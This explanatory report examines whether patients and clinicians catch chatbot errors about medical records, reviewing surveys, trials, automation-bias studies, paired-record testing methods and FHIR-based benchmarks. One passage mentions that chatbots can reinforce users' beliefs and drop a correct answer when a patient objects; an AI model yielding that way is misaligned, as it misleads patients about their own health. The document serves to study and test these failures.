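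Omissions may be the hardest errors to notice. A summary of a patient's diabetes that leaves out her September glucose result can still be accurate in every sentence. To catch the omission, she would have to remember the test and wonder why the summary doesn't mention it.

### What patients know about themselves

The argument that users notice errors in their own records is strongest for medicines and medical history. If the model lists lisinopril as a current medicine for a patient who stopped taking it because it made her cough, she will probably object at once, whereas a doctor who had never met her might believe the list. She would also know if the model listed an operation she never had, and she can check any number against the laboratory report.

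Patients find such mistakes in their doctors' notes. Bell, Delbanco and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors*, surveyed patients of three American health systems in 2017. Of the 136,815 people they invited, 22,889 had read at least one visit note in the past year and answered the questions about mistakes. Of these, 4,830 (21%) had found something they thought was a mistake, not counting spelling errors. About two in five of those 4,830 called their worst example somewhat or very serious.

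Some patients relied on what they knew about their own lives, while others compared two documents:

| Mistake the patient reported | What contradicted it |
|---|---|
| A gall bladder removal, gastric bypass or hysterectomy | The patient had never had the operation. |
| An active prescription | The patient had stopped taking the drug. |
| A count of 399 for CD4 cells, a type of immune cell | The laboratory result was 219. |
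| Two lymph nodes containing cancer | The detailed pathology report listed three. |
| A pregnancy sac measuring 25 mm | The ultrasound report gave 2.5 mm. |

In the last case, a clinician had advised ending the pregnancy because the sac was 25 mm wide and no embryo was visible. The patient found the same measurement in another document and noticed that the two values differed by a factor of ten.

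Another patient's scan report compared "5 × 3 cm" with an earlier "5 × 4 mm". Either something had grown much larger or somebody had typed the wrong unit. The patient could see that the numbers were odd but couldn't tell from them which explanation was right.

Bell and colleagues counted only the mistakes that patients reported, so the survey can't show how many mistakes patients missed. They probably missed many, since earlier work cited in the paper suggests that at least half of electronic records contain an error. Nobody checked the patients' reports against their records. Only 22% of those invited replied, and people who had found a mistake may have been more likely to do so.

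These were also errors in the record, and no chatbot was involved. Still, someone who notices a hysterectomy she never had in a doctor's note should also notice it in a chatbot's summary. The survey is weaker evidence about errors that arise when a model misreads a correct record.

Training and education seemed to help patients notice mistakes. Among patients who worked in health care, 31% had found a mistake, compared with 19% of other patients. The figure was 26% for people with a master's degree or doctorate and 12% for those who had not gone beyond high school. A similar gap remained for serious mistakes after the team accounted for age, health and the number of notes each person had read. The people who most need a plain explanation of their records may therefore be the least likely to catch a mistake in that explanation.

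Bell and colleagues report that 18,437 patients (80.5%) felt confident or very confident in their ability to find mistakes. The paper gives the same number for patients in good health, so one of the two figures may be a copying error.

Surveys in London found somewhat lower rates. Freise, Neves and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of Patients' Ability to Review Electronic Health Record Information*, asked users of a patient portal whether they had noticed an error that day. Users reported one in 26 of 210 responses (12%). One person found a blood glucose result that seemed to belong to another patient, perhaps one with the same name. Others found wrong addresses, missing appointments and a CT scan listed as an X-ray, which patients can recognise as errors without medical knowledge. In a later survey of the same portal's users, *Patients' Willingness and Ability to Identify and Respond to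 Errors*, 79 of 445 patients (18%) had noticed errors in their records.

Users had more difficulty with test results. In about a quarter of the responses that Freise and colleagues collected, users had trouble understanding something in their record. One user wanted to know how much to worry when a result was out of range.

### Reading a result without help

A user can catch a model calling a high result normal only if they can judge the result independently. *Patient Experiences With Online Laboratory Test Presentations From Access to Activation* (Lustria, Atrinawati and colleagues, 2026) reviews 39 studies of how patients deal with test results online.

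Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues showed 1,817 American adults a standard table of test results. It included an HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over roughly three months, of 8.4%. Doctors diagnose diabetes at 6.5% or higher. Only 51% of the participants recognised 8.4% as outside the reference range. People who were better with numbers were more likely to recognise a clearly abnormal HbA1c.

The other half would have had little reason to doubt a chatbot that called 8.4% normal. But the experiment used a general sample of adults, and people with diabetes who have the test several times a year may do better. Lustria's earlier survey supports this. It tested 276 adults with chronic conditions who already used portals to view their results. Most scored well on questions about invented laboratory results, but they rated their own understanding as low and preferred to have a doctor explain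 the results.

Experienced patients can still misjudge results. Fraccaro and colleagues asked 20 kidney transplant patients to judge results of low, medium and high risk. The patients had the most trouble with medium-risk results and often chose a follow-up that didn't match the recommended care. Changing the display did not significantly improve their accuracy, but with only 20 patients, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit.

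Changes over time are also difficult to read. Monkman and colleagues showed 24 people a graph of potassium results modelled on a real laboratory portal. Eighteen found at least one feature confusing, and only two said they would seek urgent follow-up for a value outside the range. Many of these people might not have questioned a model that misreported the trend.

People can also miss an error because it agrees with something they already believe. In design workshops with 14 patients, Nystrom and colleagues found that many thought higher HDL cholesterol was bad, although it typically goes with a lower risk of heart disease. A chatbot that made the same mistake would have confirmed their belief.

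Patients who check a result from memory are probably more likely to notice an error in its general meaning than in its exact value. Morrow and colleagues tested ways of presenting cholesterol and diabetes results to 144 older adults. Spoken or written explanations and video helped them interpret the results but did not help them remember the numbers. A patient may therefore notice that "your cholesterol is fine" contradicts what her doctor told her, but miss a wrong digit in the value.

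Many patients now see their test results before anyone has explained them. In a 2024 sample of more than 829,000 American outpatient results, patients opened 69% before the clinician who had ordered the test did. If they then ask a chatbot to interpret the results, they may have no doctor's comment to compare its answer with.

### Choosing among a model's suggestions

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that offers some evidence of how well people filter out a chatbot's mistakes. The trial gave 1,298 British adults invented medical scenarios and asked them to name the conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups each used a different model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they normally would,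 mostly search engines and trusted websites such as the NHS site.

| Who answered | Named at least one relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Participants using a model | Below 34.5% | Below 44.2% |

The control group was better at naming relevant conditions than the people using models, and about as good at choosing an action.

Participants were only slightly better than chance at separating the models' correct suggestions from the wrong ones. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of which 38.7% were correct. Picking from the models' suggestions at random would have given about 34%.

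A condition counted as "correct" if it was on a list drawn from four doctors' judgements. Some of the other suggestions may have been reasonable, which would make the participants' poor filtering less worrying. The participants were also choosing between possible diagnoses, which is harder than checking whether a medicine is still current.

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that in 16, the participant's first message left out information the model needed. A connected record could reduce this problem by supplying test results and past illnesses that the user forgets to mention, but it would not help the user decide which of the model's suggestions to believe.

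Some participants caught mistakes and steered the conversation away from them. One seems to have deliberately held back details, then used them to test the model's suggestions. Others judged the model by its manner, and one explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

The team also had GPT-4o play the patient. These simulated patients named relevant conditions in 61% of cases, more often than people did, and their scores in each scenario were unrelated to the real participants' scores. Simulated patients are therefore poor predictors of which errors people will notice.

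Participants in the trial read about someone else's symptoms, so they lacked the main advantage patients have with their own records, which is memories to check the model's answers against. The models date from 2024 and newer ones make fewer medical mistakes, but that doesn't show people have become better at recognising the mistakes that remain.

### Trust in weak answers

People also find poor answers convincing when they aren't asked to make a diagnosis. For *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer patients' questions, and had GPT-3 answer them too. Four doctors rated the accuracy of GPT-3's answers. The team then chose 30 of its accurate answers, 30 of its less accurate ones and 30 answers written by doctors.

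In one experiment, 96 people each read ten questions with answers, without knowing who had written the answers. They rated 95% of the accurate GPT-3 answers as valid, compared with 87% of the less accurate GPT-3 answers and 81% of the doctors' answers. They were about as willing to follow the less accurate answers as the others.

The less accurate group included answers that were doubtful or incomplete, since an answer could qualify if three doctors marked it "maybe" and the fourth marked it "yes". The 87% is therefore not the share of false answers that people accepted. The doctors' answers were often clumsily written, and participants found them harder to understand, which may explain their low score.

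In a separate experiment, participants guessed whether a doctor or a machine had written each answer. They were right about half the time, and were roughly as confident in their wrong guesses as in their right ones.

A warning may make people more alert to errors. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 198 people classified samples with the help of an AI system that made mistakes. Of those who were warned about errors, 93% later said they had noticed some, compared with 82% of the others. But people may say they noticed errors because they were told to expect them, and noticing one error doesn't mean catching the rest.

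### No direct comparison yet

No published experiment appears to have compared how well people detect the same errors in their own record and in a stranger's, so the claim that errors about one's own record are harder to notice is a reasoned hypothesis. Bell and colleagues studied people reading about themselves, but without a chatbot. The chatbot experiments can't measure the effect of seeing one's own numbers in an answer because they used strangers' questions or invented cases.

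Shekar and colleagues acknowledge that their participants lacked a real patient's knowledge and emotional involvement. Knowledge should help people catch errors, but fear or hope may make a false statement easier to believe.

Scientific American's *A third of Americans say they've asked AI* describes an extreme case in which a 75-year-old man in Seattle died of a treatable leukaemia after reportedly refusing treatment, because AI-generated evidence wrongly suggested that he had a rare complication. The article doesn't establish whether a model had read his records, so the error may not have involved them. The case does show that a patient can accept a false claim about his own health even when his life is at risk.

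KFF Health News' *An AI Assistant Can Interpret Those Lab Results for You* describes Judith Miller, a 76-year-old from Milwaukee who asked Claude about a high carbon dioxide result and a low anion gap, a measure of the balance of salts in the blood. After she sent her doctor several messages, the doctor repeated the blood work and added a test she had suggested. The results were normal. Her account doesn't show whether she could have told if Claude's explanation was wrong. Justin Honce, a neuroradiologist quoted in the article, thinks recognizing such errors can be very difficult for patients without medical training.

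Cait DesRoches co-wrote the 2017 survey and heads OpenNotes, which campaigns for patients' access to their notes. She told Scientific American that there is little research on what happens when people treat a chatbot as a health authority.

### What a user would need to know

Whether a user notices an error probably depends less on whose record it is than on the kind of error. For the invented patient, the seven kinds described at the start would require different knowledge:

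| Kind of error | What she would need to know | Where she could find it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong item fetched | She had a newer glucose test in September. | Her memory or the list of results |
| Number tied to the wrong test | The 4.6 is her potassium. | The list of results |
| Wrong unit | Her 6.9 is in mmol/L, or about 124 mg/dL. | The list of results and a conversion |
| Wrong range | Her laboratory's upper limit for the 104 is 99. | The list of results |
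| Wrong time | She stopped lisinopril before the September test. | Her memory |
| Outdated text taken as current | She no longer takes lisinopril. | Her memory |
| Relevant item left out | The September glucose exists and matters for her diabetes. | Her memory and some medical knowledge |

She is well placed to catch the errors about lisinopril because they conflict with something she did. She could find most of the errors involving numbers by opening the list of results, but she has to suspect a problem first, and many wrong numbers look plausible.

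The user may catch the wrong range more easily than it seems, because her record marks the glucose of 104 as high. A model that calls the result normal contradicts a flag she may already have seen. She would still have to decide which to believe, and the model might offer a fluent explanation for ignoring the flag.

Suspecting an error is also easier than proving it. Fowler doubted his F immediately, but he turned to two doctors to refute it.

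A user's objection can also be wrong, since patients forget when they stopped a drug or confuse two operations. Scientific American warns that chatbots can reinforce what users already believe, so a model might abandon a correct answer when a patient objects. The patient's memory is most useful as a reason to recheck the record, which may be more reliable for a date several years ago.

### Clinicians have the training but little time

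A doctor would probably notice that 104 and 6.9 are in different units. But clinicians are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's recommendation despite evidence against it.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists each rated 50 mammograms after seeing ratings that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten of these ratings were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

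| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists were right less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The gap may overstate the harm somewhat, because correct suggestions may have raised the scores in the first column. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a study of 223 health professionals that did measure unaided performance, and wrong recommendations made them significantly less accurate than they were without help.

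PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues that is closer than mammogram reading to checking a written answer against a record. Twenty primary care doctors received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. The doctors could edit each draft before sending it.

In one study, 20 doctors reviewed AI-drafted replies to patient portal messages. According to Epocrates, they sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unchanged, and 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors failed to deal adequately with the errors. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that all but one sent at least one reply containing an error. Three-quarters of the doctors still considered the drafts safe. The patients were fictitious, so the doctors had no personal knowledge of them to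 draw on.

Training in AI use doesn't remove the problem. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases and could consult GPT-4o. The group given suggestions with serious errors inserted by the researchers scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than the group given error-free suggestions. Only about 70% of the participants consulted the model, so the difference in scores probably understates the effect on those who did.

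Doctors may spend longer correcting an AI draft than writing the reply themselves, according to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026). The researchers analyzed 146,000 online conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care doctors, and compared AI drafts with real replies.

Robert Wachter, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, told Scientific American that he sometimes has to spend the first ten minutes of a 15-minute appointment talking a patient out of a chatbot's advice. He can do that only if the patient mentions the advice, and a patient who has noticed nothing wrong may not think to mention it.

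## How to test for these errors

Patients and clinicians miss some of the errors models make about records, so developers need to test for them. The simplest test is to ask a model questions about a record and compare its answers with an answer key. But a correct answer doesn't prove that the model read the record correctly. A model that never opened the invented patient's prescriptions could still be right that she isn't taking lisinopril.

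A paired-record test exposes many of these lucky answers. It compares a model's answers to two versions of a record that differ in one known way. Software engineers call the general method metamorphic testing, and *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) lists many such changes for ordinary text. For example, moving an adverb should not change the answer, but swapping "before" and "after" should.

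### Five changes to one record

A tester could make these changes to the invented patient's record:

| Change | Question | Answer from the original | Answer from the changed record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convert the September glucose from 6.9 mmol/L to 124 mg/dL | Has my glucose gone up since last year? | Yes, by about a fifth | The same |
| Remove the unit from a glucose of 25 mmol/L | Is my latest glucose too high or too low? | Far too high | The model asks for the unit |
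| Move the potassium test from 4 September to 4 May 2026 | Was I taking lisinopril when I gave this sample? | No | Yes |
| Duplicate the September note | Which medicines do I take now? | Metformin | The same |
| Mark metformin as stopped | Which medicines do I take now? | Metformin | None |

Most of the changes need further edits to keep the record consistent. When the tester converts the glucose result, they also have to change its range and LOINC code. For the missing-unit test, both versions contain a glucose of 25 instead of the patient's own result of 6.9, which can only be in mmol/L. The tester also has to delete the range and the code, because either would reveal the unit. In the metformin test, the tester has to delete the copied sentence that says she takes metformin. Otherwise the record would contradict itself, and the best answer would mention both entries.

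The new values should also be possible. *Metamorphic Testing for Clinical ML Models* (2026) discards any altered record with a value outside physiological limits. Impossible values should be used only to test whether models notice them, as in the test by Pan and colleagues described earlier.

Mistakes in the altered records can look like mistakes by the model being tested. *DeVisE* (2025) describes 166,731 altered hospital notes, each with one vital sign or personal detail changed. A model had extracted the original vital signs from the notes, and the researchers found and corrected errors in about 5% of them. It also helps to check the versions against each other. In *PatientFlowSynth*, Cuturrufo, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduced faults into sets of matched records. Checking each task by itself caught none of the 1,536 faulty versions, but comparing the versions within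 each set caught every faulty set.

### Scoring a pair

A pair should count as passed only if both answers are correct. Otherwise, a model that ignored every change would do well on the converted unit and the duplicated note, and one that always asked for the unit would do well whenever the unit was missing.

| Original record | Changed record | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | The model handled the change. |
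| Correct | Wrong | The change probably caused the error. |
| Wrong | Correct | The correct answer may be an accident. |
| Wrong | Wrong | The model can't do the task in either version. |

Numerical answers need a small margin for rounding. *Metamorphic Testing for Clinical ML Models* gives the rule for changes that shouldn't affect the output:

```
| f(x′) − f(x) |  <  ε

x  = original record       f = the model's output
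x′ = changed record        ε = largest difference allowed
```

A model can also answer the same question differently from one run to the next. If it is right 80% of the time on each version, and the two answers are independent, it will get both versions right in only 64% of pairs, even if the change has no effect. The tester should run each version several times and check whether answers differ more between versions than between runs of the same version.

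### A right answer for the wrong reason

PatientFlowSynth is the closest existing test to the set above. It contains 18,000 tasks that Cuturrufo and his co-workers, all Oracle Health employees, made from the records of 225 synthetic patients. In one kind of task, the model has to judge whether a patient received a vaccine at a particular visit. The correct label is "supported" if the record shows the vaccination was completed, "refuted" if it shows the vaccination was not done, "conflicting evidence" if it shows both, and "insufficient evidence" if it shows neither.

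The model also has to cite the items it relied on. Full success requires correct labels, exactly the right citations and a complete search.

FHIR marks a completed visit as "finished", so a model that searches for "completed" visits may find none. The main experiment tested a hint explaining this by giving GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, 3,600 tasks with and without it.

| Measure | Without the hint | With the hint |
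|---|---|---|
| Full success, all tasks | 40.7% | 51.3% |
| Correct label when evidence was missing | 49.2% | 29.3% |
| Adequate citations when evidence was missing | 71.4% | 97.0% |

The hint improved the overall score but lowered the score on tasks with missing evidence, probably because the model had been getting some of those tasks right by accident. According to the search logs, the model without the hint found the right visit in only 661 of the 900 tasks with missing evidence. When it failed to find the visit, it could still answer "insufficient evidence" and be marked correct. With the hint, it found the visit in all 900 tasks but often misjudged what it found. Its accuracy barely changed on the 661 tasks in which it found the visit both times.

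The hint raised full success from 35.9% to 80.4% for GPT-5.6 Terra but made no clear difference for Claude Opus 4.8 or Gemini 3.1 Pro.

A related test changes the question and leaves the record alone. In *EHR-RobustGym*, Qiao, Jin and colleagues (2026) wrote 5,486 pairs of questions about MIMIC-IV records. Only one question in each pair has an answer. One unanswerable question asked a model to find the first insulin dose after a patient's potassium exceeded 6.0 mmol/L. The model reported a dose given at 09:00, but the high potassium result came at 10:00 and no insulin followed it.

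Average success across seven large models fell from 62.2% on answerable questions to 37.9% on unanswerable ones. These are the results for laboratory tests and medicines for three of them:

| Model | Tests, answerable | Tests, unanswerable | Medicines, answerable | Medicines, unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 93.8% | 68.5% | 60.4% | 48.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.3% | 58.2% | 63.2% | 53.8% |
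| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.4% | 19.2% | 58.5% | 22.6% |

The drop includes more than invented answers, because a model that correctly declined an unanswerable question still failed if it didn't show evidence of what was missing. Most of the 12 models in the study were also inconsistent, succeeding in all four attempts less than half the time.

### Counting the errors that nobody catches

Even a well-designed test gives a misleading picture if it ends in a single accuracy figure. Suppose two systems each give 1,000 answers. The first makes errors in 5% of them, and users catch 80% of those errors. The second makes errors in only 2%, but users catch just 20%. The uncaught error rate is the share of all answers that contain an error the user doesn't notice:

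```
uncaught error rate = error rate × (1 − share of errors caught)

first system:    0.05 × (1 − 0.80) = 0.010, or 10 in 1,000
second system:   0.02 × (1 − 0.20) = 0.016, or 16 in 1,000
```

The second system is more accurate, but more of its errors go uncaught. This could happen if the first system invents operations, which patients recognise as false, while the second misreads numbers in plausible ways.

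Severity can reverse the ranking again. *Toward expert-level medical text validation with language models* (Aali, Bikia and colleagues, 2025) uses a four-level scale, from errors with no clinical importance to those that could lead to unsafe decisions. If six of the first system's ten uncaught errors were at the top two levels, and only one of the second system's sixteen, most people would prefer the second. Reporting a separate rate for each level is better than reporting one weighted total, because a total requires deciding how many trivial errors equal a dangerous one.

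Users can also doubt correct answers. If users of the first system doubted 10% of its 950 correct answers, they would wrongly doubt 95 answers while catching 40 false ones.

An overall score can miss the errors that matter, even when experts or other models do the grading. In the earlier examples, a model judge missed almost all the wrongly dated home medicines, and quality scores hardly changed when summaries repeated planted diagnoses.

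### What zero errors can prove

A developer who finds no serious errors in a test can't conclude that the rate is zero. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with that result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

```
(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3
p ≈ 3/n        because ln(1 − p) ≈ −p when p is small
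```

After 300 trials without an error, the true error rate could still be about 1%, or 1,000 errors in 100,000 answers. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 trials without an error.

The trials must also be independent. In the study by Ramaswamy and colleagues, ChatGPT Health answered all 128 questions about textbook emergencies correctly. If those trials were independent, the rule of three would put the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about 2.3% (3/128). But the questions were variants of only four emergencies, so the result is weak evidence of how often the product would fail on other emergencies.

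### An experiment with seeded errors

The uncaught error rate depends on how many errors users notice, and the existing evidence on that comes from other people's records or from errors in doctors' notes. An experiment could directly measure how many errors users notice and test whether they are better or worse at noticing errors about themselves than errors about other people.

Researchers would recruit patients who can view their own records and randomly assign them to two groups. One group would read a model's answers about their own records, and the other would read answers about a stranger's de-identified record of similar length and complexity. Both groups could open the record behind the answers. Beforehand, clinicians would check that the answers were correct, and the researchers would then insert an error into one of them, such as a glucose result in the wrong unit or a stopped drug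 listed as current.

Each kind of error would have to be equally common in both groups. Only participants who have stopped a drug can receive the second example about their own record, so the researchers would need to sort participants by the errors their records allow before assigning them to groups.

The study would measure two outcomes, error detection and intended action. For detection, participants would mark any statement that seemed wrong and explain why, and the researchers would also count correct statements that participants marked as wrong. For intended action, participants would say what they would do next, such as nothing, check the record, call a doctor or change a dose. A missed error that would lead a patient to stop a medicine matters more than one she would never act on.

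If people catch 50% of errors in their own records and 35% in a stranger's, the experiment would need about 170 people per group, with one seeded error each, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Comparing all seven kinds of error would take many more people.

The experiment involves telling some people false things about their health, so it needs approval from an ethics committee and strict safeguards:

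- Participants agree beforehand that some answers may contain deliberate mistakes.
- Researchers correct the error before the participant leaves the session, show the correct entry in the record and check that the participant has understood it.
- A clinician is available throughout.
- Nobody takes part while waiting for a serious diagnosis.
- No seeded error about a person's own record could cause immediate harm, such as advice to stop insulin.

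Because of these safeguards, participants would expect mistakes and probably look harder for them than ordinary users do. The detection rates would then be too high, although the comparison between the groups would still be fair. The last rule would also limit tests of the most dangerous errors to strangers' records.

### Checking answers that patients really received

Clinicians can instead check the answers that a product gives to consenting patients. This method requires no planted errors and shows how often errors occur in normal use. To measure how often patients notice errors, researchers could ask each patient whether anything in the answer seemed wrong, then share what the clinicians found. Researchers would still have to correct any dangerous error at once.

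Clinicians should work out their own answer from the record before they see the model's. In the medication reviews from north-west England, the clinician saw the model's answer first, which probably influenced the verdicts. Two clinicians should check each answer independently, because even experts disagree.

The main drawback of checking real answers is that it takes many of them to find enough errors. At an error rate of 2%, 1,000 answers would contain about 20 errors, or fewer than three of each kind if all seven kinds were equally common. Seeded errors are more efficient for comparing the kinds, but checking real answers is the only way to learn how common each kind is.

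### Tests of error detection and cancer care

Aali and colleagues offer the most useful severity scale. For their dataset, MedVAL-Bench, 12 physicians graded 840 model-written texts, including summaries, translations and answers about medicines. The researchers had told the models to put errors of varying severity into most of the texts, and they then tested whether other models could grade the risk as the physicians did.

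GPT-4o recognised 83.5% of the texts that physicians considered unsafe. Training with the MedVAL method made it less likely to flag safe texts by mistake, but it then recognised 79.2% of the unsafe ones. The dataset contains no questions about tables of structured data, so these scores don't measure whether a model would notice a potassium value reported as glucose.

In *MedErrBench*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how well models detect errors in medical cases in English, Chinese and Arabic. They made most of the cases from exam questions, writing one version with the correct answer and one with a wrong answer. One of the ten error types covers mistakes about laboratory values, such as treating an HbA1c of 5.2% as proof of diabetes. The best model in English, Doubao 1.5, correctly judged whether a case contained an error 77.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for GPT-4o and roughly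 50% for guessing. The benchmark doesn't rate errors by severity, and most of them are mistakes of medical knowledge.

Omissions are easier to measure with a checklist written for each patient. In October 2026, Zhang, Wang and colleagues published 17,688 checklist criteria for 405 patients with nasopharyngeal cancer in *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care*. They gave each of 30 models only the evidence available at the relevant point in the patient's care, and a language model acting as judge marked each criterion.

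The models failed in different ways on different tasks. When they assessed how far the cancer had spread, 48.2% of the decision criteria were wrong and 3.1% were missing. For follow-up care after treatment, 1.0% were wrong and 30.4% were missing. A test that checked only for false statements would have missed nearly all the failures in follow-up care.

Broad, open-ended requests also lowered the quality of decisions for all 30 models, by a median of 10.5 points out of 100. Patients often ask broad questions, so a test that uses only precise ones could miss many omissions. The judge agreed with clinical experts on 80.1% of the criteria, close to the 84.0% agreement among the experts. However, the criteria cover only one disease, and the models didn't have to fetch any data.

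### Benchmarks built on FHIR records

*MedAgentBench* (Jiang, Black and colleagues, 2025) requires models to fetch the data themselves. Its 300 tasks use the records of 100 Stanford patients. In one type of task, the model must report a patient's latest magnesium level from the past 24 hours, converted to mg/dL, or −1 if there is no result. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best of the first 12 models tested, completing 69.7% of the tasks.

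A second version, described in *Medmarks* (2026), came with better instructions, calculation tools and a memory that adds a new instruction after each failure.

Lee, Bach and colleagues (2025), in *FHIR-AgentBench*, wrote a harder test with 2,931 questions about real hospital patients. An average record has about 9,000 items and would fill 3 million tokens, so the model has to choose what to fetch. Three failures show how a search can go wrong:

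| The model had to find | Correct answer | Model's answer | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often staff had recorded output from a patient's ostomy (a surgical opening) | 68 times | 0 | It searched procedures, but the record stores these entries as observations. |
| When a patient's breathing rate first fell below 23 that day | 02:00 | No result | It searched for a LOINC code, but the hospital used its own code. |
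| How many famotidine prescriptions a patient had during the last hospital visit | 1 | 0 | The drug's name was in a separate linked item. |

Each wrong answer is that no matching record exists. A user could easily believe this, because an app that answered "you have never been prescribed famotidine" would sound as if it had checked.

The best model in the original study, o4-mini, answered 50% of questions correctly. In *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents in Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR)*, Knorr, Müller and colleagues (2026) found that Gemini 3 Flash scored 52% and GLM-5 scored 59% on a subset of 424 questions. A small model, Qwen3-8B, improved from 20% to 77% after training on this kind of task. Some of that gain probably comes from learning how this dataset stores its data. Even after training, the model didn't reliably follow links to drug names.

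Newer benchmarks use longer tasks. *PhysicianBench* (2026) includes tasks that run from reading the record to placing orders and writing notes. In *HealthAgentBench* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 completed 43 of 75 healthcare tasks (57.3%), and GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 each completed 38 (50.7%). The benchmark excludes any category in which every model passed every task, so these scores are lower than they would be on a typical mix of work.

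| Test | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| MedVAL-Bench | Whether a model can grade the risk of errors in medical text | Structured data |
| MedErrBench | Whether a model can find a planted mistake in a case | Patients' full records, severity |
| Cancer rubrics | Errors and omissions at each stage of care | Fetching data, other diseases |
| MedAgentBench | Simple lookups and orders | Long clinical tasks |
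| FHIR-AgentBench | Finding and calculating facts in long records | Severity, explanations for patients |
| PatientFlowSynth | Judging the same claim from four versions of a record | Free-text answers, how often errors occur in practice |

None of these tests measures whether a user would notice the error. Most also test models inside different software from what patients use. *MedicalHarness* (2026) tested five models with five versions of the surrounding software, and found that the software and its interaction with the model explained about a quarter of the variation in results. A hospital or company therefore needs to test the complete product it plans to use.

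### Safeguards that researchers have tested

Running calculations as code has the strongest evidence. In FHIR-AgentBench, o4-mini's score rose from 20% to 50% when it could write programs to process the items it had fetched. It found slightly fewer of the relevant items with code, so the gain came from handling the data better. But code alone barely reduced Llama 3.1 8B's unit errors in the study of medical calculators.

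Ordinary software could prevent some of those errors by converting units before the model reads the record. None of the benchmarks above measures the effect of this safeguard separately. The second version of MedAgentBench came with calculation tools, but its developers also changed the instructions. Testers could measure the safeguard's effect directly by running the paired test with the converted glucose both with and without the conversion step.

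Such a converter would need the name of the substance measured, because the conversion factor is 18 for glucose and about 4 for calcium. It would also convert a mislabeled result without correcting the error, as with the urine protein result that was more than 80 times too high. Keeping the original value and unit beside the converted ones would let a patient match the answer to her laboratory report.

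Explaining the record's status codes to the model can help a great deal. Cuturrufo and colleagues tested this on altered versions of 74 real patients' records. When the prompt fully explained how to interpret each status, full success rose from 62.7% to 97.1% for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 62.5% to 99.2% for Terra. Each model then recognised missing evidence in all 148 attempts, up from one for Luna and none for Terra. The 148 attempts were two runs on each of 74 cases, so by the 3/n rule the true error rate could still be about 4%. The explanation also contained the rules that the researchers used for scoring, so the result measures how well the models follow instructions.

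An incomplete explanation can increase errors. One note described which statuses make a test result usable but didn't mention that the result also needs a value. With this note, Luna wrongly labelled the claim "supported" in 15 of 32 cases where evidence was missing, compared with 3 of 32 with an irrelevant note.

An answer that links each statement to its source row is easier to check but can still be wrong. In the experiment with the hint about finished visits, adequate citations became much more common in the tasks with missing evidence, while correct labels became less common. A model could cite the invented patient's lisinopril prescription and still list the drug as current. The link would help her only if she opened it and understood the word "stopped".

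In EHR-RobustGym, general instructions to check the evidence had small and uneven effects. On unanswerable questions, they raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's success by 6.1 percentage points and lowered GPT-5.4's by 0.5. Training helped the small Qwen3-14B much more, raising its success from 12.1% to 70.4% on answerable questions and from 5.9% to 62.6% on unanswerable ones. Software can also check a model's work as it runs and help it recover from mistakes. *MedHarnessBench* (2026) reports that such a system improved the results of all eight agents tested on 342 healthcare tasks. The system combined several safeguards, including monitoring and authorisation, so the improvement can't be attributed to checking alone.
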